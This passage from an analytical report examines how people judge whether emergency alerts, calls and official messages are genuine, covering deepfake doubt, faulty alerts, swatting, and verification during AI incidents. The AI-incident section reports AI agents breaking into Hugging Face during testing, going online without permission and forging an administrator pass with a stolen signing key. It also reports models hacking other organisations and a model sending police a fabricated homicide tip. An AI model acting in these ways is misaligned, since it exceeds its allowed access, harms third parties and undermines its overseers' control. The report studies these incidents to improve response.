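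Researchers would also need warnings to reach different people at different times. If police forces launched the same campaign region by region, a few months apart, and the warnings caused doubt, that doubt should rise in each region soon after the launch there. A national political row or a new wave of fakes would tend to affect every region at once.

National tests of alert systems would be a good time to measure the campaign's effect, because millions of people receive a genuine message at a known time. Interviewers should ask what people thought the message was and what they did first, and mention AI only afterwards, since mentioning it can prompt doubt. If 5 percent of recipients took the alert for a fake in regions without the campaign and 7 percent did in regions with it, researchers would need roughly 2,200 recipients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.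 YouGov reached about 4,200 recipients in one day, which is almost enough for both groups. But governments announce tests in advance, so even a well-run study would probably find less doubt than an unexpected alert would cause.

Surveys of people who opt out of emergency alerts need only small changes. They should list "I couldn't tell whether they were real" as a possible reason, and they could ask for a screenshot of people's alert settings instead of relying on memory. On social media, researchers should start with clips they have already verified and count how many of the replies call them fake. This would include people who believed the clips, whom a search for the word "deepfake" misses.

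## Reported cases: real messages dismissed and fake ones believed

Reported cases can show what surveys usually miss, such as what a person received, why they doubted it and what happened next. A case would directly support Beaty's worry if someone dismissed a genuine message because they feared it was AI-generated or fake, and harm followed. The cases from recent emergencies in Texas, California and the Pacific each lack at least one of these elements. Two American cases from 2021 come closer, but they involve ordinary videos.

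### Police alerts that looked like spam

In May 2026 police in Austin, Texas, told nearly 52,000 residents to shelter in place because a "dangerous violent person with warrants" was nearby. The alert was genuine, but some recipients didn't believe it. One wrote on Reddit, "I thought it was fake text because it didn't mention Austin", according to KUT News' *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts*. Others thought its link to a longer message looked like spam.

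Days later, more than 1,300 people in another part of the city received an alert telling them to "evacuate immediately". About an hour afterwards, a second message announced the end of a "shelter in place" order, although the first had told people to leave. In a neighbourhood chat group, one resident said the alert looked like a phishing scam. Some residents rang 311, the city's information line, to check, and learned that an armed suspect was behind an apartment complex.

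Both alerts went out through a regional system that people have to sign up for, so even people who had asked for alerts mistook a real one for a fake. Many local agencies can send messages through it without consulting anyone, and the police had not coordinated with the city's emergency managers. Jim Redick, who helps run the system for the city, said the alerts should have named the agency sending them.

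Nobody quoted by KUT News mentions AI. Residents were suspicious because the text named no place and included an unexplained link, which would have raised suspicion before chatbots existed. Years of scam texts, and of advice not to tap links in them, may well have taught people to react this way. The case is some evidence that fear of fraud can make people distrust emergency messages, but not that deepfake warnings do.

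It is also unclear whether anyone acted on their doubt. Someone already at home who dismissed a shelter order as spam would still have been indoors. KUT News mentions no injuries.

On 17 May, during a shooting spree, the police coordinated with the city before sending a citywide alert that named the areas to avoid and told people how to get updates. Martin Ritchey, who runs emergency communications for the coalition behind the system, thought the alert struck the right balance, though nobody appears to have counted how many people believed it. The police have since promised to identify themselves consistently and to use templates so that their messages look alike. Ritchey also pointed out that sending a message late, or not at all, can be worse than sending a bad one.

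### Real videos that people called deepfakes

In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off the squad. Video forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye" to conclude that the video was fake, according to Ternovski and colleagues.

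In this case the idea of deepfakes clearly led the officer to reject a genuine video, which harmed the woman he accused. But he was weighing evidence for a criminal case and had time to ask an expert. A resident facing a flood has much less time and much more to lose by wrongly dismissing a warning as fake.

Ternovski and colleagues also mention a genuine video that Donald Trump, then president, shared on Twitter in January 2021, in which he conceded the 2020 election. Some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake, even though he had posted it on his own account, which should have been good evidence that it was real. They had a strong reason to hope it wasn't, and calling it a deepfake let them keep hoping. Someone who can't bear to leave her animals behind may have a similar reason to hope that an evacuation order is fake.

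### The Los Angeles alerts

On 9 January 2025, two days after devastating wildfires broke out around Los Angeles, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, a smaller blaze. *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025) reports that it went to nearly 10 million people. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but the original warning kept repeating through the night, waking people. *Faulty evacuation alerts woke Los Angeles residents in a panic*, by Jarvie, Toohey and Castleman, describes people 20 miles from any fire receiving the warning. In one home, it reached only one of two phones, the mother's or the daughter's.

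County staff were confused too. "We didn't send anything out. Promise", one coordinator texted a colleague on 10 January. The county wrote to a general mailbox at the Federal Communications Commission to ask for help. A congressional investigation by Representative Robert Garcia later found that a fault in software from an outside company, Genasys, had probably caused the first false alert. Genasys has since added a notice that appears before a user sends a county-wide alert.

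The first warning was genuine but wrong for nearly everyone who received it. The repeats are harder to classify because they came through the official channel, but nobody at the county had chosen to send them. If a resident had asked the county whether it had just issued a warning, the truthful answer would have been no, even though nobody had forged the message.

Kevin McGowan, the county's emergency management director, told people who got an alert to check on a county website or by phone whether it applied to them. Kathryn Barger, an elected county supervisor, called this "absolutely absurd" because residents should not have to check an official evacuation alert. Both had a point. If, for example, the warning applied to 20,000 of the 10 million people who received it, someone who knew nothing else would have had a 0.2 percent chance of being one of them, far below the 2 percent at which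 leaving was worthwhile in the earlier flood example. That person was right to check, but anyone who could see smoke should have left at once. Barger was concerned that people might also stop to check the next alert, even when it was accurate.

The alerts linked to one of the websites that McGowan recommended as a check, but the site crashed shortly after the first alert went out.

While officials apologised at a news conference on 10 January, at least three more of the faulty alerts sounded on phones in the room. People reasonably ignored them because they knew about the fault. Jarvie and colleagues also report that many residents were ignoring official alerts and relying on Watch Duty, an app that maps fires and evacuation zones. They mention misinformation and low trust in government as background, but a day of faulty alerts is a simpler explanation. Ron Galperin, a former city controller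 who had written two reports on the city's alerts, thought many people used such apps because the information was easier to follow, not necessarily because they distrusted the government.

The deaths in these fires point to a failure to send alerts in time. By late January the authorities had confirmed 17 deaths in the Eaton Fire, all in neighbourhoods west of North Lake Avenue in Altadena. *Flawed emergency alert systems meant to warn residents lagged* (Keller, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that those neighbourhoods had received no evacuation warning or order by 12:07 a.m. on 8 January, although people had reported house fires there more than an hour earlier. The orders did not expand until just before 3:30 a.m. One Altadena resident, Susan Lee Streets, had signed up for alerts but got none for her neighbourhood until after 3 a.m., about five hours after her family had decided to leave.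 The false countywide alert came more than a day later, so doubts about it can't have contributed to these deaths.

Similar errors have happened since. In Utah, an evacuation alert for the Rocky Canyon Fire reached phones outside the intended area and confused people across the north of the state (KSL, *Summit County Sheriff's Office explains faulty wildfire evacuation alert*).

### Fakes during emergencies

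During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, AI-made videos showed huge waves flooding coastlines, some made to look as if they were filmed from aeroplane windows. Anyone in the danger zone who believed them would have headed uphill, as they needed to. Grok's false claim that the alerts had been cancelled was only a line or two of text, but it was more dangerous, because anyone who believed it would have stayed on the beach.

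The videos could have done harm later if someone who had believed one learned that it was fake and decided that the alert was exaggerated too. Beaty doesn't name anyone who did this, or anyone who stayed because of Grok. His account shows what people could see on their phones that evening, but not what they did.

Scammers may also have begun to fake evacuation orders. Collier's blog post *The Fake Evacuation Scam Could Empty More Than Your Neighborhood* reports that in 2026 residents of one Colorado county received calls telling them to leave immediately when no order existed. The post doesn't name the county, so the case still needs to be verified. Collier suggests burglary as a motive but acknowledges that investigators haven't confirmed one.

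Collier tells people who get a suspicious call not to follow its instructions until they have verified the evacuation through official sources, and he lists pressure to leave immediately as a warning sign. This advice is risky because a deputy calling about a fast-moving wildfire would apply the same pressure. Collier also gives residents a better test than the caller's tone by explaining that real orders come through the county's alert system and that officers go door to door during mandatory evacuations.

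In July 2026, the Douglas County Sheriff's Office in Colorado also said that scammers were imitating law enforcement with audio taken from voicemails, according to 9NEWS's *Calls imitating law enforcement* (2026). Gavato's *Fremont County Sheriff's Office warning of someone spoofing agency's number* (2026) reported the same month that someone was faking the sheriff's phone number in another Colorado county. These incidents may be unrelated to the evacuation calls, but they mean that neither a deputy's voice nor a familiar number proves that a call is real. In a controlled test, researchers also got ordinary smartphones to display forged emergency alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing can masquerade as emergency alerts for disasters, researchers warn*.

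In November 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, got a call from her mother's number. The caller said someone was threatening her mother with a gun, and the woman heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother's. She called 911. Police tracked the phone to her mother's workplace, saw its location move and stopped a car, then learned that the call was an AI scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025).

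The city had published a warning about this kind of call a month earlier, telling residents to "be skeptical of the voice" and to listen for unnatural rhythm, missing breaths and flat emotion (City of Lawrence, 2025). It is not known whether the woman had read it. Those signs would have been hard to judge in a background voice anyway, and calling 911 was a sensible response to what she heard.

Pranksters have sent relatives AI-made pictures or videos of a homeless man inside their home, and police in at least four states have received break-in reports as a result, according to NewsNation's *What is the 'AI homeless man prank'?*. Police near Detroit said officers were racing to these calls with lights and sirens. People fooled this way may hesitate to report a real intruder they see in a photo, though NewsNation describes only people who believed the fakes.

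### Hoax calls to 911

Swatting means making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's home, school or workplace. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reported for NPR that swatters increasingly use AI-made voices and sound effects, with remarkably believable results. Like people who receive emergency alerts, dispatchers must decide quickly whether a frightening message is real.

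The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a survey of 766 people who work in or with American emergency call centres. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 641 of them reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year, and 262 reported calls with AI-generated voices, which they identified by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. The second figure could be too high, because a human reading from a script may also sound flat, or too low, because a good voice clone would have gone unnoticed. The survey was voluntary, so centres with a swatting problem may have been more likely to respond.

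Dispatchers must treat every report as valid until they have definite proof of a hoax, which protects genuine callers. In Contact Center Pipeline (2026), D. Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, a company that sells 911 technology, says that when a call seems doubtful, the safest course is often to send responders anyway and tell them about the doubt. DeMar cites the risk of "accidentally neglecting a real crisis".

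The decision rule for evacuation orders shows why it helps to tell responders that a call may be a hoax. Suppose a dispatcher is 90 percent sure that a reported shooting is a hoax, and that ignoring a real shooting would do 50 units of harm. Ignoring the call then has an expected harm of 5 units. If armed officers burst into an innocent family's home expecting a killer, they might do 10 units of harm, so sending them has an expected harm of 9. If the officers know that the call may be a hoax and approach carefully, the harm might fall to 2 units and the expected harm to 1.8. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubt can improve a response without preventing it.

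In August 2026 the FBI updated its list of signs that an emergency call may be a hoax. The signs include vague or inconsistent details, mispronounced street names, a calm manner that doesn't fit the emergency, and a single caller where there should be several. Real callers can show any of these signs. A tourist may mispronounce the street, a woman hiding from a gunman may be unable to answer questions, and a fire on a remote road may have only one witness. The FBI therefore tells people to consider the signs in context, not individually.

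A hoax call can also lead to a genuine alert. On 21 August 2025 Villanova University in Pennsylvania sent a campus-wide alert about an active shooter during a mass for new students. Police arrived within minutes and found no shooter, and the university's president called it a "cruel hoax", as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact. Looking for the alert on the university's website would not have told students whether there was a gunman. Only a search of the campus could show that, so students were right to take cover.

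People learn from these hoaxes, as they did from Carnation's sirens, that a real alert can be wrong. The hoaxes may be harder to stop, because they don't come from a fault that a university can repair. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that one group targeted ten major universities at once in 2025.

### Ordinary confusion and doubt about AI

The genuine messages in these cases met different kinds of doubt.

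| Genuine message | Did people dismiss it? | Reason for doubt | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin police alerts, 2026 | Some thought them fake, but their actions are unknown | Missing details and a link that looked like spam | Confusion |
| Cheerleader video, 2021 | Yes, a police officer did | He thought it was a deepfake | A false accusation |
| Trump's concession video, 2021 | Yes, some supporters did | They suggested it was a deepfake | None |
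| Los Angeles evacuation alerts, 2025 | Yes, many residents did | Repeated official errors | Panic and lost trust |
| Pacific tsunami alerts, 2025 | Unknown | Fake videos and a chatbot's false all-clear could have caused it | None linked to the fakes |
| Villanova shooter alert, 2025 | No | None reported at the time | Fear and a large police response |

Austin and Los Angeles are mainly cases of ordinary confusion, and clearer messages and working software would have prevented most of it. Only the two videos from 2021 are clear cases of people suspecting AI. Neither came from an emergency, and we don't know whether the doubters had heard a deepfake warning. The tsunami is the best example of AI adding to the confusion around a real alert, but the evidence doesn't show whether this affected anyone's decisions.

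These cases show that a person can call a message "fake" without having AI in mind. Researchers who counted the word "fake" in complaints about emergency alerts would therefore overestimate the effect of deepfakes unless they also asked people what they meant. The cases can't show how common each kind of doubt is.

### Why dismissed messages leave few records

People who fall for a fake usually find out, because they lose money or the police arrive and find no hostage, and somebody writes a report. A woman who deletes a genuine flood alert as spam may never learn that it was real. If the flood misses her house, she has nothing to report, and if she drowns, nobody can ask her why she stayed. Investigators may be able to establish that her phone received the alert, but not that she took it for a fake.

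Most doubt also does no visible damage. Suppose 50,000 people receive a genuine alert and 500 of them (1 percent) decide it is fake. If the hazard injures one in every 1,000 people who ignore the alert, about one doubter would be injured for every two such alerts. Disbelief could therefore stay at a worrying level for a long time before it produced a case that a journalist could describe. Austin's doubters are on record only because they complained online and a local newsroom followed it up.

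Databases of AI incidents are also poorly suited to recording genuine messages dismissed as fakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*, for example, describes a Telegram channel called Torswats that reportedly sold swatting calls made with synthesised voices, some of which led to lockdowns and armed police responses. The entry identifies who allegedly built the AI system, who used it and whom it harmed. If a father hangs up on his real daughter because he thinks her voice is a clone, the case doesn't fit this format, because no AI system took part in the call.

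Even hoaxes are poorly recorded. In the call centre survey, 60 respondents couldn't say how many swatting incidents they had handled, and 277 said that no central or outside agency tracked their data. Agencies have no shared definition of swatting and often file cases under headings such as "false alarm". The survey report gives no figure for genuine calls that dispatchers mistook for hoaxes, so it doesn't show whether suspicion is hurting real callers.

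This helps explain why commentary on the subject so often lacks an example. Beaty names nobody who hesitated at a genuine warning, and Collier says fake evacuation calls could make people less likely to trust real warnings but doesn't describe anyone who lost trust. Both ideas are plausible, and the harm would be easy to miss, but examples would also be missing if the problem were rare. Beaty's statement that hesitation leads to deaths is therefore a prediction when he applies it to deepfakes. Researchers could test the equivalent claim about false alarms because officials keep records of warnings and of the storms that follow.

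News coverage is also biased in the opposite direction, because journalists are keen to report on AI. If someone died after publicly dismissing an evacuation order as a deepfake, the story would probably make national news. Many such deaths would be hard to miss, but a few delays or near misses could easily go unnoticed.

Agencies could collect better cases cheaply. After a real evacuation, they could ask a sample of residents the same questions that researchers could ask after a national test. Call centres could separately count the calls that dispatchers suspected were hoaxes but that turned out to be real, and record how long help took to arrive.

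## Trusted channels during an AI incident

When an AI system does something dangerous, the news has to pass between people who may never have spoken before, and at each step somebody has to decide whether a message is real. An engineer tells a manager, and the company tells whoever the system has harmed and perhaps a government. An official may order the company to switch the system off, and the authorities may have to warn the public.

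Small doubts add up when a message must pass through several people. Suppose four people in a row must each accept a true message before the public hears it. If each accepts it promptly 95 percent of the time, the public hears it promptly about 81 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, that falls to about 66 percent.

The threshold rule for evacuation orders applies here too. The worse it is to ignore a real message, compared with obeying a fake one, the less sure the recipient needs to be before acting.

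| Who must believe whom | What a fake could do | What doubting a real message could cost | How sure to be before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager believes an engineer's report | Stop useful work for some hours | The system goes on doing harm | Not very |
| Another organisation believes the developer's warning | Trick staff into handing over logins | Stolen passwords keep working | Not very, to search its own records; nearly certain, to share anything |
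| A company believes an official's order to stop | Cut off people who rely on the system | The system runs on through the emergency | Depends on who relies on it |
| A company believes an order to restart | Put a dangerous system back to work | Some hours of lost service | Nearly certain |
| The public believes the government | Cause panic, or send people to a criminal's website | People stay in danger | Not very, if the action is cheap |

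An order to restart an AI system needs much more proof than an order to stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous system running does 50. An engineer should obey an order to stop if she thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that it is real. Obeying a fake order to restart would do the greater harm, so she should wait until she is more than 98 percent sure that the order is real. If she is 70 percent sure that the voice on the phone belongs to her boss, she should obey it when it tells her to stop and refuse when it tells her to restart. These thresholds change when people depend on the system. If stopping it would disrupt an ambulance service and do 20 units of harm, the threshold for stopping rises to about 29 percent.

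### Staff and managers

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two weeks earlier, on 27 June, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen one agent using the message board and others going online without permission.

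Nothing suggests that anyone thought the June alert was fake. Staff believed it enough to trace the cause, then misjudged how serious it was. People who ignored tornado alerts often gave a similar reason.

OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond when they are unsure about an alert. Under the plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. The plan is meant to settle in advance who may pause work, who coordinates notifying affected parties and who approves a restart.

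The 30-minute rule makes sense by the threshold calculation, since pausing a test does little harm. Half an hour is also fairly short compared with the almost 13 hours that the agents in the July attack took to get from one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several clusters of servers. But the rule works best for alerts from the company's own software. A call from someone who sounds like the head of security, saying that the alert was a mistake, is in effect an order to carry on, and staff should check it as carefully as an order to restart.

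### Telling the organisation that was attacked

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had been attacked by an autonomous AI system, didn't know which model was responsible, and had informed law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let software into an account.

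OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

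The two companies that needed to talk to each other had been in contact for about three days without knowing that they were dealing with the same incident. Neither had disbelieved the other, but they lacked the one fact that connected their investigations.

The matching details worked rather like a password, because a prankster who rang Hugging Face to claim responsibility couldn't have named the stolen credentials. But a criminal who had stolen them could have, so such details prove only that a caller knows about the attack. Hugging Face would still have needed another way to confirm that it was talking to OpenAI.

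An organisation that has noticed nothing wrong will find it harder to judge whether a warning is genuine. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations (PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A scammer might also call and claim that his company's AI has been inside the organisation's servers.

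An organisation that gets such a call can take easy precautions at once, such as searching its own records and changing its passwords, without first deciding whether the caller is genuine. It shouldn't give the caller a login or install a "fix" until it has rung the company on a number it found for itself.

During the response, commercial AI providers' safety filters also blocked genuine requests from Hugging Face staff, who were trying to analyse the attack. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Providers could avoid this by registering emergency response teams in advance, so that a team can prove who it is when it needs help.

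### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to think up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

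Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, nine days later and 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

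The filter was right this time, but one success doesn't show that it can separate true tips from false ones. A real witness with a vague memory might write much the same message. To judge the filter, the police would have to know how many genuine tips it discards.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed what its model had done, when nobody outside the company had a warning to doubt. When Anthropic did tell the police, they could check the story themselves because the fake tip was still in the website's records. An organisation that keeps the messages its spam filter rejects can later confirm a warning like this one. It should also give AI companies a better way to send warnings than the public form, where the spam filter may reject them too.

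The Philadelphia case was one of several that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is sensible for security, but it leaves an outsider who doubts the account with nobody to call to check it. The White House responded with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

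### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The act defines such incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the files that make up a model) or from losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An invented police tip fits none of these. The Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, could fit only the last, and even that is debatable.

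The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 have two days to submit a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health and some other harms.

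These deadlines are for telling the authorities, so they would do little for a police department with a false tip in its records, or for a business that doesn't know an AI agent has been inside its servers. They are also slow for an emergency, since even the two-day deadline is longer than the agents needed at Hugging Face.

California's act also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps anyone who sees something a company would prefer to hide. But this brings Philadelphia's problem, because a hoaxer or an AI agent can also fill in a form. The Office of Emergency Services will need to recognise quickly when a report really comes from a developer. Developers could make that easier by registering named contacts and phone numbers with the office before an incident.

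### Messages from officials

Criminals already impersonate the officials who would deal with an AI incident. The FBI has traced one campaign back to 2023. Impostors posing as White House officials, cabinet members or members of Congress typically text a target and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. They may then discuss trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or ask for money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to someone else. Many of the first targets were current or former officials and their contacts. Someone using AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted foreign ministers and senior American officials, according to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*.

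Some impostors ask for an authentication code that lets them copy the victim's contact list. A message that mentions the right colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the sender is genuine.

When a known contact writes from a new number or app, an FBI notice advises recipients to confirm the change through a route they have already verified. It tells them not to open links until they have confirmed the sender, and to ask their own security officials or the FBI when in doubt. This is good advice. The notice also suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, though it acknowledges that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The listening experiments give little reason to rely on those cues.

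The notices cover fraud and don't mention shutdown orders, though governments do give AI companies instructions of that kind. PBS has reported that Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive. If an official called a company at night from an unknown number and told it to switch off a system at once, everything about the call would match the FBI's description of a fake. A duty manager who had read the notices might spend an hour confirming the order, which would be the right response to most frauds.

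An operator who can't tell whether an official's order to shut down an AI system is genuine has better choices than obeying or refusing. She could stop the system from taking on new work while she calls the official's department on a number she already has. A partial stop does less harm if the order is fake, so she can act with less certainty. Dispatchers do something similar when they send police to a 911 call they doubt and tell the officers about their doubts.

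### Telling the public

The public first heard of the July attack when its victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI admitted its part later that month and described the attack at a security conference in early August. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both published reports on 26 August.

METR was in effect a second channel for anyone who didn't trust OpenAI's account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted considering the risk that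 its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

METR's check didn't cover how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of when it learned what. Hugging Face's post of 16 July independently supports part of that account, because it shows that Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it.

None of these were emergency alerts. If an AI system disrupted a water supply, for example, officials would need people to act within hours and couldn't wait six weeks for investigators. People can't see an AI incident the way they can see smoke, so they'd have fewer ways to confirm it themselves. They might also ask a chatbot, which could be the system at fault.

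The alert itself could also prompt doubt. If an official message warns that "an AI system is sending false official messages," a reader could reasonably apply the warning to that same message, as some viewers of the Romney clip seem to have done with the warning above it. An agency that has to send such an alert should therefore identify the false messages as exactly as it can and tell people where to confirm the real one. That source needs to be more reliable than the Los Angeles website that crashed, and local radio would be a sensible addition.

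### Four protections compared

Organisations can prepare for fakes in several ways, and each can also lead someone to reject a real message.

| Protection | What a faker would need | How it can cause needless doubt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back list | Control of a number already on the list | Nobody answers, or the number has changed | The FBI recommends calling back but gives no test results |
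| Code word or question | The word, or a private memory | A real caller forgets | One reported success, at Ferrari |
| Signed message | The sender's secret key | The signing system is down, so a real message arrives unsigned | Agents forged a pass at OpenAI after reading a key |
| Rehearsal | Knowledge of the routine | Staff take a real alert for a drill | Workplace training trials come closest |

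A call-back list should name several people for each organisation. If each contact answers within five minutes 60 percent of the time, a caller with one name will get no answer in that time 40 percent of the time. With three names, that falls to about 6 percent, assuming that one contact being unavailable doesn't make the others more likely to be unavailable too. Staff should also keep a copy on paper or on a separate system, because attackers may be able to read files on the network or block access to them.

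The Hugging Face attack shows why the backup channel matters. The agents got into the company's workplace messaging platform, so staff had good reason to stop using it for sensitive messages. But according to the FBI, impostors also suddenly suggest moving to another app. If everyone has agreed beforehand which app or phone line to use when the main one is unsafe, they can switch to it without suspicion and treat a request to move anywhere else as suspicious.

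Code words work in organisations much as they do in families, and a missing word is weak evidence of a fake for the same reason. They are harder to keep secret in an organisation because more people know them, and anyone who overhears a word can reuse it. A question about a shared memory avoids some of these problems. A Ferrari executive stopped an impostor with such a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. The case is encouraging, but executives who asked a question and were fooled anyway have less reason to tell a reporter. The method also fails between strangers, and a police sergeant and an AI company's night manager will usually be strangers.

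The sender's software signs a message by using a secret key to add a code, which the recipient's software checks with a matching public key. If anyone alters the message, the check fails. Signing does more than the other methods to reduce needless doubt, because the recipient doesn't have to ring anyone or remember anything. But a valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. In July 2026 the agents read a signing key inside one of OpenAI's systems and forged an administrator's pass, which that system accepted. A signature also can't show that a message is correct. If Los Angeles County had signed its alerts, the faulty ones would presumably have carried valid signatures too.

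Rehearsal is the only one of the four that gives people practice at believing a true message. To provide that practice, an exercise has to mix genuine instructions with the fakes and count how many of the genuine ones staff reject. Drills can also be mistaken for real attacks, as happened in 2018 when a Hawaii employee sent a false missile alert. Staff who face constant unannounced drills could make the opposite mistake and ignore a real attack.

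A small organisation that can afford only one of these should probably start with the call-back list. It is cheap, it works between strangers who have exchanged numbers, and the caller usually knows when it has failed, whereas a message signed with a stolen key still looks genuine.

### Trained staff and the general public

Much of this advice rests on research about ordinary people. The evidence that deepfake warnings make people give less weight to genuine material comes from online volunteers judging videos and headlines, and the evidence that voices are poor proof of identity comes mostly from listeners who didn't know the speakers. Applying either finding to a security engineer or a government duty officer is an inference.

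Trained staff may do better. They know what a normal message looks like, they usually have colleagues to ask, and their instructions may tell them what to do when unsure. The rules for American 911 dispatchers, for example, keep a dispatcher's doubts from delaying help. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to have a similar effect.

They may also do worse. Officials and security teams hear far more warnings about impersonation than most people do, and employers may discipline someone who falls for a fake but never find out about a real message they ignored. Staff who receive many alerts a day could tire of them, as Ukrainians seem to have tired of air-raid sirens. A junior engineer may hesitate to halt expensive work because of a call that might be fake, even where the rules allow it. Professional experience didn't stop the Pennsylvania police officer from deciding by eye that a genuine video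 was a deepfake.

An employer could find out which effect is stronger by running the workplace trial suggested earlier. It would show half the staff a notice like the FBI's, then send everyone an unexpected but genuine safety message. If 95 percent of unwarned staff and 90 percent of warned staff obeyed, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few security teams are that large, but a government department is, and several AI companies could pool their results.
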